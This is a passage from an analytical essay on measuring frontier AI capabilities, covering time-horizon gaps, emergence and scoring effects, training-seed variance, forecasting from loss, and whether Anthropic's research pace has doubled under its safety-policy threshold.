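| Claude Opus 4.1 | 114 | 0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 0.74 |

The 12 gaps average 0.48 doublings. The largest, between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is 5.4 times the average, well above the 3.1 expected if the gaps were random. It covers 45% of the range, and the chance of at least one random gap that large is about 12 × 0.55¹¹, or roughly 1.5%. Taken at face value, this is evidence of two groups, one below 10 minutes and one above 50.

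But METR had measured 33 models on those tasks, and the apparent break comes from leaving some of them out. A thread in *tdko's shortform* on LessWrong gives METR's time horizon for Gemini 2.5 Pro as 39 minutes. Adding that one model raises the probability from 1.5% to about 6%. Ho and colleagues also place several models between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in ability, including GPT-4.5, o1-mini and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their formula for converting ability into a time horizon predicts between 15 and 30 minutes for these three. If we add them at their predicted values, along with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the largest gap is just below Claude Opus 4.5. It is about twice the average gap, while the largest gap expected by chance is 3.4 times the average.

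Ho and colleagues' own table of 17 notable models, which uses a different scale, also shows no gap larger than chance would produce. The largest of its 16 gaps, between Claude 2.0 and GPT-4, is 2.6 times the average gap, while random spacing would produce a largest gap of 3.4 times the average.

The check could easily miss a real break. With 12 gaps, the largest would have to cover about 39% of the range to have less than a 5% probability of arising by chance. The check also assumes that models are independent and fall evenly along the logarithmic scale. Shared developers and release dates undermine these assumptions, as they do for the earlier tests. Two companies made 12 of the 13 models in the table, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were released nine months apart.

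### Why a model is a band

Every figure in the table depends partly on *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, which includes the choice of prompts, tools and computing budget. METR runs models inside a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and manages its steps. When METR switched to new evaluation software but kept the same tasks, its estimate for GPT-4o fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Much of this change was noise, but GPT-4o and o3 performed significantly better with the old software.

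Changing the tasks made a bigger difference. When METR enlarged its task set, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, neither of which had changed, grew from sixfold to about elevenfold.

A model that runs out of time or tokens fails tasks it might otherwise have solved, so its score depends partly on its computing budget. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Retraining can change a model's score even more, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot control who retrains it. For a dangerous capability, the upper end of a model's range of scores matters most, since a determined attacker can keep trying prompts and tools long after the testers have stopped.

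The statistical uncertainty is also large. On the original tasks, METR's interval for GPT-5 ran from 68 to 281 minutes, which includes the estimates for seven of the other 12 models in the table. Comparisons between models are more precise than this suggests, because the intervals account for how results could vary with an entirely different sample of tasks, while the models were all tested on the same tasks. But the full interval applies to a fixed threshold, so if the threshold were 200 minutes, nobody could have said with confidence whether GPT-5 was above or below it.

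Uncertainty bands widen as models reach the top of a test. By Epoch's formula, a model whose score rises from 145 to 150 should gain 24 percentage points on ARC-AGI, but one whose score rises from 166 to 171 should gain less than one. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks, and its *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set as nearly saturated.

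METR has responded by using longer and more open-ended tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). It has also come to rely more on judgment. Earlier that month, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on one task, in which models try to speed up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic. A high score on Epoch AI's index also doesn't guarantee that a model will do well at a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none of them, not even the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

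## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

Models from different companies can be close together in capability even if each company's models improve in leaps, so the lack of a clear gap among them does not show whether capability grows gradually or suddenly. Since 2022, researchers have debated this question using the term *emergence*, which means that an ability appears at some scale of training after near-zero performance at smaller scales. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, a developer could train a harmless model and then, without warning, a somewhat larger dangerous one.

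*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples of abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked. GPT-3 models could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, models of about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while some models of 70 billion or more did much better. GPT-3 failed a test of word meanings even at its largest size, 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design but 540 billion parameters, later passed the test.

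Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. This definition combines suddenness with unpredictability, but an ability can have one without the other. A developer could predict a steep rise and prepare for it, or could be surprised by a gradual rise because it did not know when the rise would start.

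### What all-or-nothing scoring does

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the reported jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task has n steps, and a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of how it did on the others. It then completes the whole task with probability pⁿ. So in the earlier example of a 32-step attack, raising p from 80% to 95% and then 99% raised the chance of completing the attack from 0.08% to 19% and then 72%. Overall, increasing the chance of success at each step by about a quarter made the model roughly 900 times as likely to complete the attack.

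When a language model writes out a number, the steps are tokens. Let L be the model's *loss* on the right token, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. Then p = e^(−L), and

chance of a fully correct answer = e^(−nL).

The chance of getting all n tokens of an answer right, at an average loss of L per token, is 10% when nL is 2.3 and 90% when nL is 0.105. L therefore has to fall about 22-fold to raise the chance from 10% to 90%, whatever the length of the task. A longer task shifts this rise to larger models but doesn't make it steeper when model size is plotted on the usual logarithmic scale. If doubling a model's size halves its loss on these tokens, the rise takes a 22-fold increase in size. The two largest GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could test had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold difference, so the whole rise could fall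 between them and look like a sudden jump.

Three-digit addition, a well-known example of emergence, fits the formula fairly well. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reports accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% for models with 6 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. If nL falls as a fixed power of model size, the first two figures imply a power of about 0.78, and extending the curve to 175 billion parameters gives 72%. The forecast is fragile, because the 1% could be rounded from anything between 0.5%, which would give 81%, and 1.5%, which would give 63%, but even the lower result predicts most of the jump. The forecast also relies on the small models succeeding sometimes.

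Short tests can hide very low success rates. A model that completes 0.08% of tasks needs about 1,260 attempts per success on average, so it will probably score zero on a 100-question test. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more multiplication and addition questions, every GPT-3 model they tested scored above chance. When they rescored the same answers by counting wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring methods. One requires the answer to match the correct text exactly, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option.

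### When the whole task is what counts

A jump that disappears under partial credit can still matter, depending on how useful partial success is. A translation with one wrong word in twenty is almost as useful as a perfect one, so exact matching exaggerates the difference between the models that produce them. But a 32-digit key with one wrong digit doesn't work. For someone who needs the key, the jump from 0.08% to 72% correctly describes what changed, and the smooth rise in accuracy per digit only explains it. Some attacks that take many steps are closer to the key, because one failed step can ruin the whole attack.

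Partial credit can also overstate a model's ability. Berti and colleagues point out that if a model answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724, it has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. Scoring by digit treats this answer as nearly correct, although the model may not have understood the sum at all.

The formula is valid only if the steps are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true of tokens. Suppose a model averages 80% per step because it gets all 32 steps right on four tasks out of five and none right on the fifth. It completes 80% of the tasks, not the 0.08% the formula gives. Testers have to run the whole task as well as its parts to find out whether the formula holds.

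The formula also doesn't explain why p should rise smoothly. Wei and colleagues had already raised the scoring objection in 2022, when they found that loss on six emergent tasks improved in small models whose scores were still near chance. They called scoring at best an incomplete explanation, because abilities also emerged on many classification tasks. They added that a jump in final-answer accuracy does not explain why the intermediate steps suddenly become better than chance.

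### Jumps under smoother scoring

Later work found some jumps that smoother scoring does not remove. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that the jumps in LaMDA's multiple-choice results disappeared when they rescored the answers with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's stated probabilities are from the truth. In 2024, Du and colleagues used the same score on models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and still found jumps, according to a summary by Berti and colleagues.

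A 2025 experiment by Gu and colleagues, also summarized in the survey, suggests one way a real jump could arise. The researchers mixed invented biographies into web text. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the mixture, the model memorized almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Model size had a similar threshold, and both thresholds appeared in loss as well as accuracy. The proposed explanation is that training allocates a model's limited capacity wherever it reduces loss the most, so the biographies become worth learning only when the model is large enough. Specialist knowledge that is rare on the web might behave the same way, but the critical size depends on the mixture, so it would differ between developers with different data.

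Sun and Wang analysed two sets of models from a public leaderboard, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. This is good evidence against abilities appearing suddenly at the same size in all models. It is weaker evidence against jumps within one developer's series of models, because jumps at different sizes in different series would average out to a gradual rise.

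### Repeating the same training run

Most published curves use one training run at each model size. Zhao and colleagues, discussed earlier, also trained small models from scratch on addition and counting, with 200 random seeds at each size for addition and 250 for counting. The addition models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. The counting models were trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested on sequences of 60.

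At many sizes, the addition models split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group. The counting models behaved similarly, and their curves depended on which runs the researchers picked. Accuracy jumped suddenly with seed 93 at every size but rose in nearly a straight line with seed 205, although the data and settings were the same. As the addition models grew, their most common score jumped from low to high, but the share of runs that scored above 20% rose gradually, apart from one abrupt increase between two and three layers. The average score of those runs also rose gradually.

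A smooth change in probability can produce a sudden jump in scores, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a failed training run scores 5%, a successful one scores 95%, and the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score then rises steadily, from 14% to 32%, 50%, 68% and 86%. But a researcher who trains one model at each size will see only scores of 5% and 95%. There is a 57% chance that the scores will show a single jump from 5% to 95%, which could come after any of the first four sizes. In most of the remaining cases, a larger model lacks an ability that a smaller one has.

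Zhao and colleagues conclude that the jumps are real in individual models but do not mark a fixed size at which the ability becomes learnable. They do find a definite minimum capacity, however, below which models could not learn the skill. One-layer counting models were almost perfect at the lengths they had practised, but none could manage 60 numbers, however wide the layer was. In the addition experiments, a group of successful runs appeared abruptly once models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, but most runs succeeded only when the models were larger still. Above the minimum, the chance of learning the skill generally rises gradually with size, although over one range of sizes, wider counting models succeeded less often than narrower ones.

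The multiple-choice experiment tested whether something similar happens in larger language models. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the retraining data, 80 partly reset copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with 500 million parameters, split into two clusters. At 5%, most copies scored close to zero, and above 20%, every copy scored around 25% (the level of guessing) or better. The split at 10% also appeared in loss, which has no pass mark. The dip test, which checks for more than one peak, gave p < 0.001. At 5%, loss also showed clusters of weak models that were not visible in accuracy.

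Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model three times as large, showed no split in accuracy on the 10% mix, and all its copies scored around 25% or better. This fits the idea that larger models learn more reliably, but the larger model also went through its training data five times and the smaller one only twice. The larger model's accuracy did split when the researchers reduced the share of questions further, though they tried only 20 seeds for each of those mixes.

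These experiments tested harmless skills in small models, which is a long way from dangerous capabilities. The Qwen copies also shared almost all of their original training, so they can't show how much complete training runs would differ. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* partly fills this gap with ten complete runs at each model size. Every model with 160 million or 410 million parameters learned to predict the next number in a repeated list, while some smaller ones never did. The ability appeared at different times in different runs, typically between two neighbouring saved copies of the model, at most 1,000 training steps apart in a run of 143,000. When the researchers imposed attention patterns from just after the jump on the copy from just before it, the earlier copy gained most of the ability.

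No one has published a comparable study of frontier models, because developers normally train each one only once. The larger models in both studies learned the skill more reliably, but frontier models are not necessarily predictable. A frontier model that is only just large enough to learn a difficult skill may learn it as unreliably as the small models learned to add.

### Forecasting an ability from loss

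Developers would not need many runs if they could predict abilities from something that changes smoothly. The obvious candidate is the loss on ordinary text during *pretraining*, the main stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token. In Du and colleagues' experiments, scores on several tests stayed at chance until this loss fell below a critical value, which was about the same for the three model sizes tested. Loss is therefore a better guide than size, but developers learn the critical value only when some model crosses it.

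*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed 46 tests from an earlier study and found that performance on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, it jumped, fluctuated, got worse or showed no trend. The pattern could also change with the setup. Scores on one common-sense test went up and down as loss fell in one study, but followed a clean curve in another that used more answer choices and differed in other details.

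Some of this irregularity may come from poor tuning. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models from 4 million parameters upward, varying settings such as the learning rate. They could find no reliable relation between size and loss when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but they found an accurate one with 256. A developer that tunes its small models carelessly could therefore mistake the resulting noise for unpredictability in the models themselves.

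Forecasts work better once a model has begun to succeed. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped loss and predicted accuracy directly from computing power. If Q is accuracy, adjusted for guessing where necessary, and C is computing power, their formula is

−log Q = A/C^α

where A and α are numbers fitted to each test. The curve has the same shape as the one that all-or-nothing scoring produces, with computing power in place of model size. It predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing power to within about two percentage points on average, over twelve tests. But the researchers fitted it only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, so it says little about an ability that no model has yet shown.

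One way to study such an ability is to train a weak model on the task directly. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) reports that this can predict when later models will manage the task from a few examples in the prompt. The method suits dangerous capabilities because anyone with a copy of a model's weights could do the same training. If a weak model learns a dangerous task after a little training, that is evidence of risk from that model as well as from its successors.

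Two models with the same loss may still differ in ability, particularly if their training data differ. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Elhady and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on Basque, one of them with 20% English mixed in. The copies ended up almost equally good at predicting Basque text, but only the one with English made an eight-point jump on multiple-choice tests. Lourie, Cho and colleagues accept that equal loss implies equal ability only when the pretraining data are the same. Near a threshold, equal loss may not imply equal ability even then. In Zhao and colleagues' Qwen experiments, the answers of the 80 copies fell into two clusters, but their losses on the training text formed a single smooth peak.

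A more specific measure predicts performance better. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models written solutions to hard problems and recorded how well each model predicted them token by token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the crucial steps of a written solution well. Rankings based on these records had an average correlation of 0.81 with the models' actual rankings on reasoning tests, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text. Within a single training run, a related measure roughly halved the error in forecasts of performance at 18 times the computing power. To use this method on a weapons task, testers would need correct solutions to it, which they would have to guard closely.

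### Abilities that appear during reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers commonly use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Sudden gains are plausible here because a model can't learn from success until it first succeeds. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on puzzles in an invented programming language, using a model with 4 billion parameters. At first, the model solved none of the test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. Training it with a reward only for complete solutions did not help.

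The researchers then gave partial credit for each check that a program passed. This score improved for about 100 training steps and then levelled off, while complete solutions remained below 0.01% of attempts. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed under 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Partial credit made the jump possible, but the partial score had levelled off long before it happened.

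*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical account of such plateaus in models trained on tasks of mixed length. While the model almost never completes the longer tasks, its few successes are lucky guesses that teach it little. Training on the shorter tasks keeps improving the skills that both need, even after scores on the shorter tasks stop rising. Once the model begins to complete the longer tasks, rewards become frequent and it masters them quickly.

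Sun and colleagues call their jump *grokking*, a term that originally had a narrower meaning: a network memorizes its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) questions whether this original kind of grokking matters in practice. It notes that attempts to find it in realistic settings had failed, and that it often looks striking because of the measure chosen. Sun and colleagues' puzzle result is harder to dismiss as an effect of scoring, since the model went from 0 solutions in 128 attempts to solving the whole family of puzzles. But that family is narrow, and the training schedule was designed to produce the ability.

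### One run near a threshold

Randomness in training weakens any inference from one run to another. Suppose 30% of runs at a given size would acquire a dangerous skill. There is a 34% chance that none of three trial runs would acquire it. The developer would need nine runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and nobody will train nine frontier models for that purpose. Randomness does not make a finished model harder to test, because the model has either learned the skill or not, and the developer can measure that directly.

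A developer therefore can't assume that a new model is safe because an earlier one, trained in the same way with the same computing power, lacked the skill. Repeating the same training run soon afterwards would have met neither of the conditions for a new assessment in Anthropic's 2024 policy. Releasing a model's weights allows many more attempts to retrain it, and each attempt may produce the skill. If each has an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 92%.

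The developer can get some warning by testing saved copies of the model during training, including during reinforcement learning, and by scoring each step of a task as well as the whole. On the 32-step task, an alert set at 90% success per step would go off when the model completed only 3% of attempts. The error rate per step would still have to fall tenfold, from 10% to 1%, before the model completed 72%. This warning would fail if the model learned a crucial step all at once, so the developer would also want to try training the model directly on the task.

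The size at which one developer's models suddenly improved at a skill is a poor general threshold, because the jump might come at a smaller or larger size in another series of training runs. The minimum capacity needed for the skill would be a better threshold, since no model below it succeeds. But researchers have so far found such minimums only for toy tasks, by training hundreds of models, and a threshold set there would also include many larger models that never learned the skill.

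## Whether frontier progress shows jumps or changes of pace

Developers train each frontier model only once, but they have released enough models since 2019 to show whether the best ones improve at a steady rate. Progress could depart from a steady trend in three ways. A *jump* is a one-off rise above trend, after which progress continues at the old rate. A *change of pace* is a lasting change in the trend's slope. *Smooth acceleration* is a gradual rise in the slope, with no single date at which the pace changes.

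Whether progress jumps or changes pace affects how much warning a safety framework gives. Suppose a company sets an alert threshold five points below a capability threshold, on an index that has been rising by 15 points a year, so the alert gives four months' warning. A jump could carry one model past both thresholds at once, but the next alert would give four months again. If the pace doubled, every later alert would give only two months, and if progress accelerated smoothly, the warning would keep shrinking.

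The table shows the points gained since the change began, using the same index.

| Months since the change | Jump of 8 points | Pace doubles to 30 points a year | Pace rises by 15 points a year, every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.5 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 15.5 | 15.0 | 9.4 |
| 12 | 23.0 | 30.0 | 22.5 |
| 24 | 38.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |

After six months the jump and the doubled pace have produced almost the same gain, so a researcher needs several models from well after the change to tell them apart.

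### Testing for a break

A standard test fits the scores with

score = a + b × t + J × D + c × (t − T) × D

where t is the date, T is the date of the suspected break, and D is 0 before T and 1 from then on. J is the size of the jump and c is the change in slope, and both can differ from zero. To test for smooth acceleration, the researcher drops the terms with D and adds one in t².

Researchers usually accept a jump or a change in slope if the estimate is at least about two standard errors from zero, which happens by chance about 5% of the time when nothing has changed. This test is fair if they chose the date T for a reason unconnected with the scores, such as the arrival of a new training method. Often, though, they put T where the graph seems to bend most sharply, and every noisy series has such a point. With ten independent dates to choose from, the chance that at least one would pass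 the test is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Neighboring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

In 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews published critical values for tests that search a series for a break at an unknown date. If the search covers the middle 70% of a long series, an estimated shift in the average level must be about 2.9 standard errors from zero to count as statistically significant. That threshold is not exact for a rising trend with a dozen models, so simulation is safer. An analyst can generate many sets of scores from a straight line plus random noise, find the best-fitting break in each, and count how often it is at least as large as the break in the real scores.

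Another approach is to judge curves by their forecasts, since a curve that fits noise will usually predict badly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves this way on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and one built from the benchmark WeirdML. The researchers fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, measured how far it missed the scores of the next six months, then added another model and repeated this.

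On the first three measures, the best forecasts used one straight line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another for all other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast, so the data showed both a jump and a change of pace. But several smoothly accelerating curves also forecast well, and on WeirdML a single straight line did best. WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a break there. The three measures on which progress sped up cover mostly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that other skills may not have sped up as much. These presumably include much of the laboratory work behind a biological weapon.

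### The time-horizon trend

Between 2019 and 2024, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. It has since risen faster, but how much faster depends on the starting model. On METR's original tasks, the horizon rose from 9.2 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling every 3.7 months on average. The doubling time is 5.6 months when measured from the first GPT-4, in March 2023, because the horizon less than doubled between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

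An industry's trend can also speed up even if no company's does. Todd gives an example from revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. The industry's total revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026, as Anthropic came to account for more of it. Progress at the capability frontier could speed up in the same way when a company that improves quickly overtakes one that improves slowly.

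### Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest candidate for a jump in 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. METR estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had a horizon of about 12 hours. If horizons double every three months, two months of ordinary progress would have raised that to about 19 hours, and six months of progress in two months would have raised it to 48. METR's interval includes both figures, so its estimate cannot show whether there was a jump.

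The case for a change of pace rests on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which uses internal as well as public benchmarks. Anthropic fitted a trend with a break and tried more than one date for it. With the break at Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times. On the second fit, the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview brought as much progress as 8.6 months at the old rate. However, the slope of 67.4 points a year depends almost entirely on one model.

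Other readings of the same data give a smaller jump. The two models' scores on Anthropic's graph look to be about eight points apart, which is six months of progress. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend line that rose by 13.6 points a year. That is five months ahead of the trend, or seven months of progress in two months if Opus 4.6 was on the line.

There are at least three explanations that involve no lasting change of pace:

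- Mythos Preview may simply have been bigger. It reportedly belonged to a new tier of models above Opus, and a step up in training compute would lift one model without speeding up later ones. Outside guesses put its compute near the industry's long-run trend, though it could still have been high for Anthropic.
- Anthropic may have tuned the model more closely to the benchmarks in its own index than to those in the public one.
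- The two months separate the announcements, and the work on the two models may have overlapped. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months later with the same score, the apparent pace would have been 24 points a year instead of 48.

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and scored only one point above the old trend, within the margin of error. This is consistent with a jump confined to the larger model, but nine days was also far too short for Mythos Preview to have helped much with developing Opus 4.7. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and credited Mythos Preview's gain to human research, but withheld the details.

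### A threshold defined by pace

Whether Anthropic has reached its threshold for AI research depends on the distinction between a jump and a change of pace. A company can reach this threshold with a model that could replace its research staff, or through a doubling in the rate of progress. For the second route, under Anthropic's policy, the company must "observe or expect" the doubling. It compares the pace with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to accelerate progress even more if it continues.

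The choice of baseline makes a large difference. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, referred to progress between 2018 and 2024. Suppose a company improved by 8 points a year in that period and then by 15 once it had reasoning models, with no significant help from AI in either period. Doubling the first rate would mean improving by 16 points a year, only one more than the company's current rate, while doubling the second would mean improving by 30.

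Measuring the pace of progress through researchers' productivity is harder than it looks. In the policy's illustration, doubling the pace raises the yearly gain from ninefold to 81-fold. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms must improve 27-fold instead of threefold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithmic progress must be three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast.

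*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) extends the calculation to include the computing power researchers need for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labor, so tripling progress takes a ninefold speed-up of the researchers. A faster pace also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra guesses that the speed-up must by now be about tenfold, close to the twelvefold that Anthropic's staff informally report. In April, however, when staff reported a speed-up of about fourfold, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a speed-up roughly ten times as large.

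An estimate of researchers' productivity therefore can't show whether progress has doubled unless people agree on how to convert productivity into progress. The productivity figures are also weak. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

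### METR's finding and the rival explanation

METR later tried to measure the pace more directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, and saw internal benchmark scores and data on computing power and staffing. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public knows less about the reasons for METR's conclusions than about the conclusions themselves.

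Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's judgment that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew METR's graph to see whether a jump at Mythos Preview would fit equally well. The table compares the results.

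| Data and method | Pace relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, METR's other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers, METR | 1.4 |
| Jump at Mythos Preview and a new slope, dprkay | 1.63 |
| Jump at Mythos Preview and a new slope ten weeks later, dprkay | 1.69 |

A jump with no change of pace fits the data on METR's graph poorly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support that explanation, but the unreleased models on the graph continue to improve too fast for it. A jump combined with a smaller change of pace remains possible. The pattern could also be noise, as dprkay points out, because the error bars are large.

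METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's older scores may understate how good its models were, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Epoch AI's public index also shows no doubling of the pace across the industry. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026. That gain of 16 points in 13 months is about the leaders' average pace since 2024. The comparison is rough and leaves out unreleased models.

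The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

In a November 2026 addition to the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) offers a different explanation, that Anthropic may just have adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI. Each company sped up once. The slope of OpenAI's trend roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and coding agents were too weak to deserve the credit, while the slope of Anthropic's roughly doubled only in late 2025. Later adoption would explain why the whole industry has sped up less than Anthropic has. However, Anthropic had released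 a reasoning model by February 2025, so the delay would have to be in how heavily it used the method. METR's reasons for crediting AI might settle the question, but they are redacted.

Anthropic could have reached its threshold even if nostalgebraist's account is a serious possibility, because the policy requires only that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

### Two statements a day apart

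Anthropic had been close to the line since the summer. In its August risk report, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet twofold. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. It agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the early-warning line. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not.

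On 2 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports the model's test results, stated that Anthropic did not think the model had met it, though the assessment was uncertain. The next day, Anthropic told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

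Both statements can be true, because one is about a model and the other is about the company's rate of progress. Suppose the baseline is 15 points a year, and the company gained 28 points in the past year and expects to gain 33 in the next. Its observed pace is 1.9 times the baseline, and its expected pace is 2.2 times. Since the policy counts expected progress, the company has reached the threshold, even though its observed pace is still below double and none of its existing models can replace its researchers.

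It makes sense to count expectations, because a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, and a company that waited for the trend would act late. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Zinner observes that the filing does not identify the future models or give the size and date of the expected acceleration, and that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing the company's forecasts for those models. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the observed pace had already crossed the threshold.

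Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. The two companies' results do not conflict, since each used its own index on its own models, and Google may have automated less of its research. Google's position has also become less clear, because in an interview published on 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI that helps build its successors as a major factor in recent gains.

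### Why a doubling

Two is a round number, and no evidence suggests that anything changes between a 1.9-fold and a 2-fold increase in pace. METR's interval is too wide to distinguish them anyway. The pace also seems to have doubled before, when reasoning models arrived in 2024. AI did little of the research behind those models, and progress afterward fits a new straight line about as well as it fits a curve. A doubled pace can therefore come from an ordinary improvement in method.

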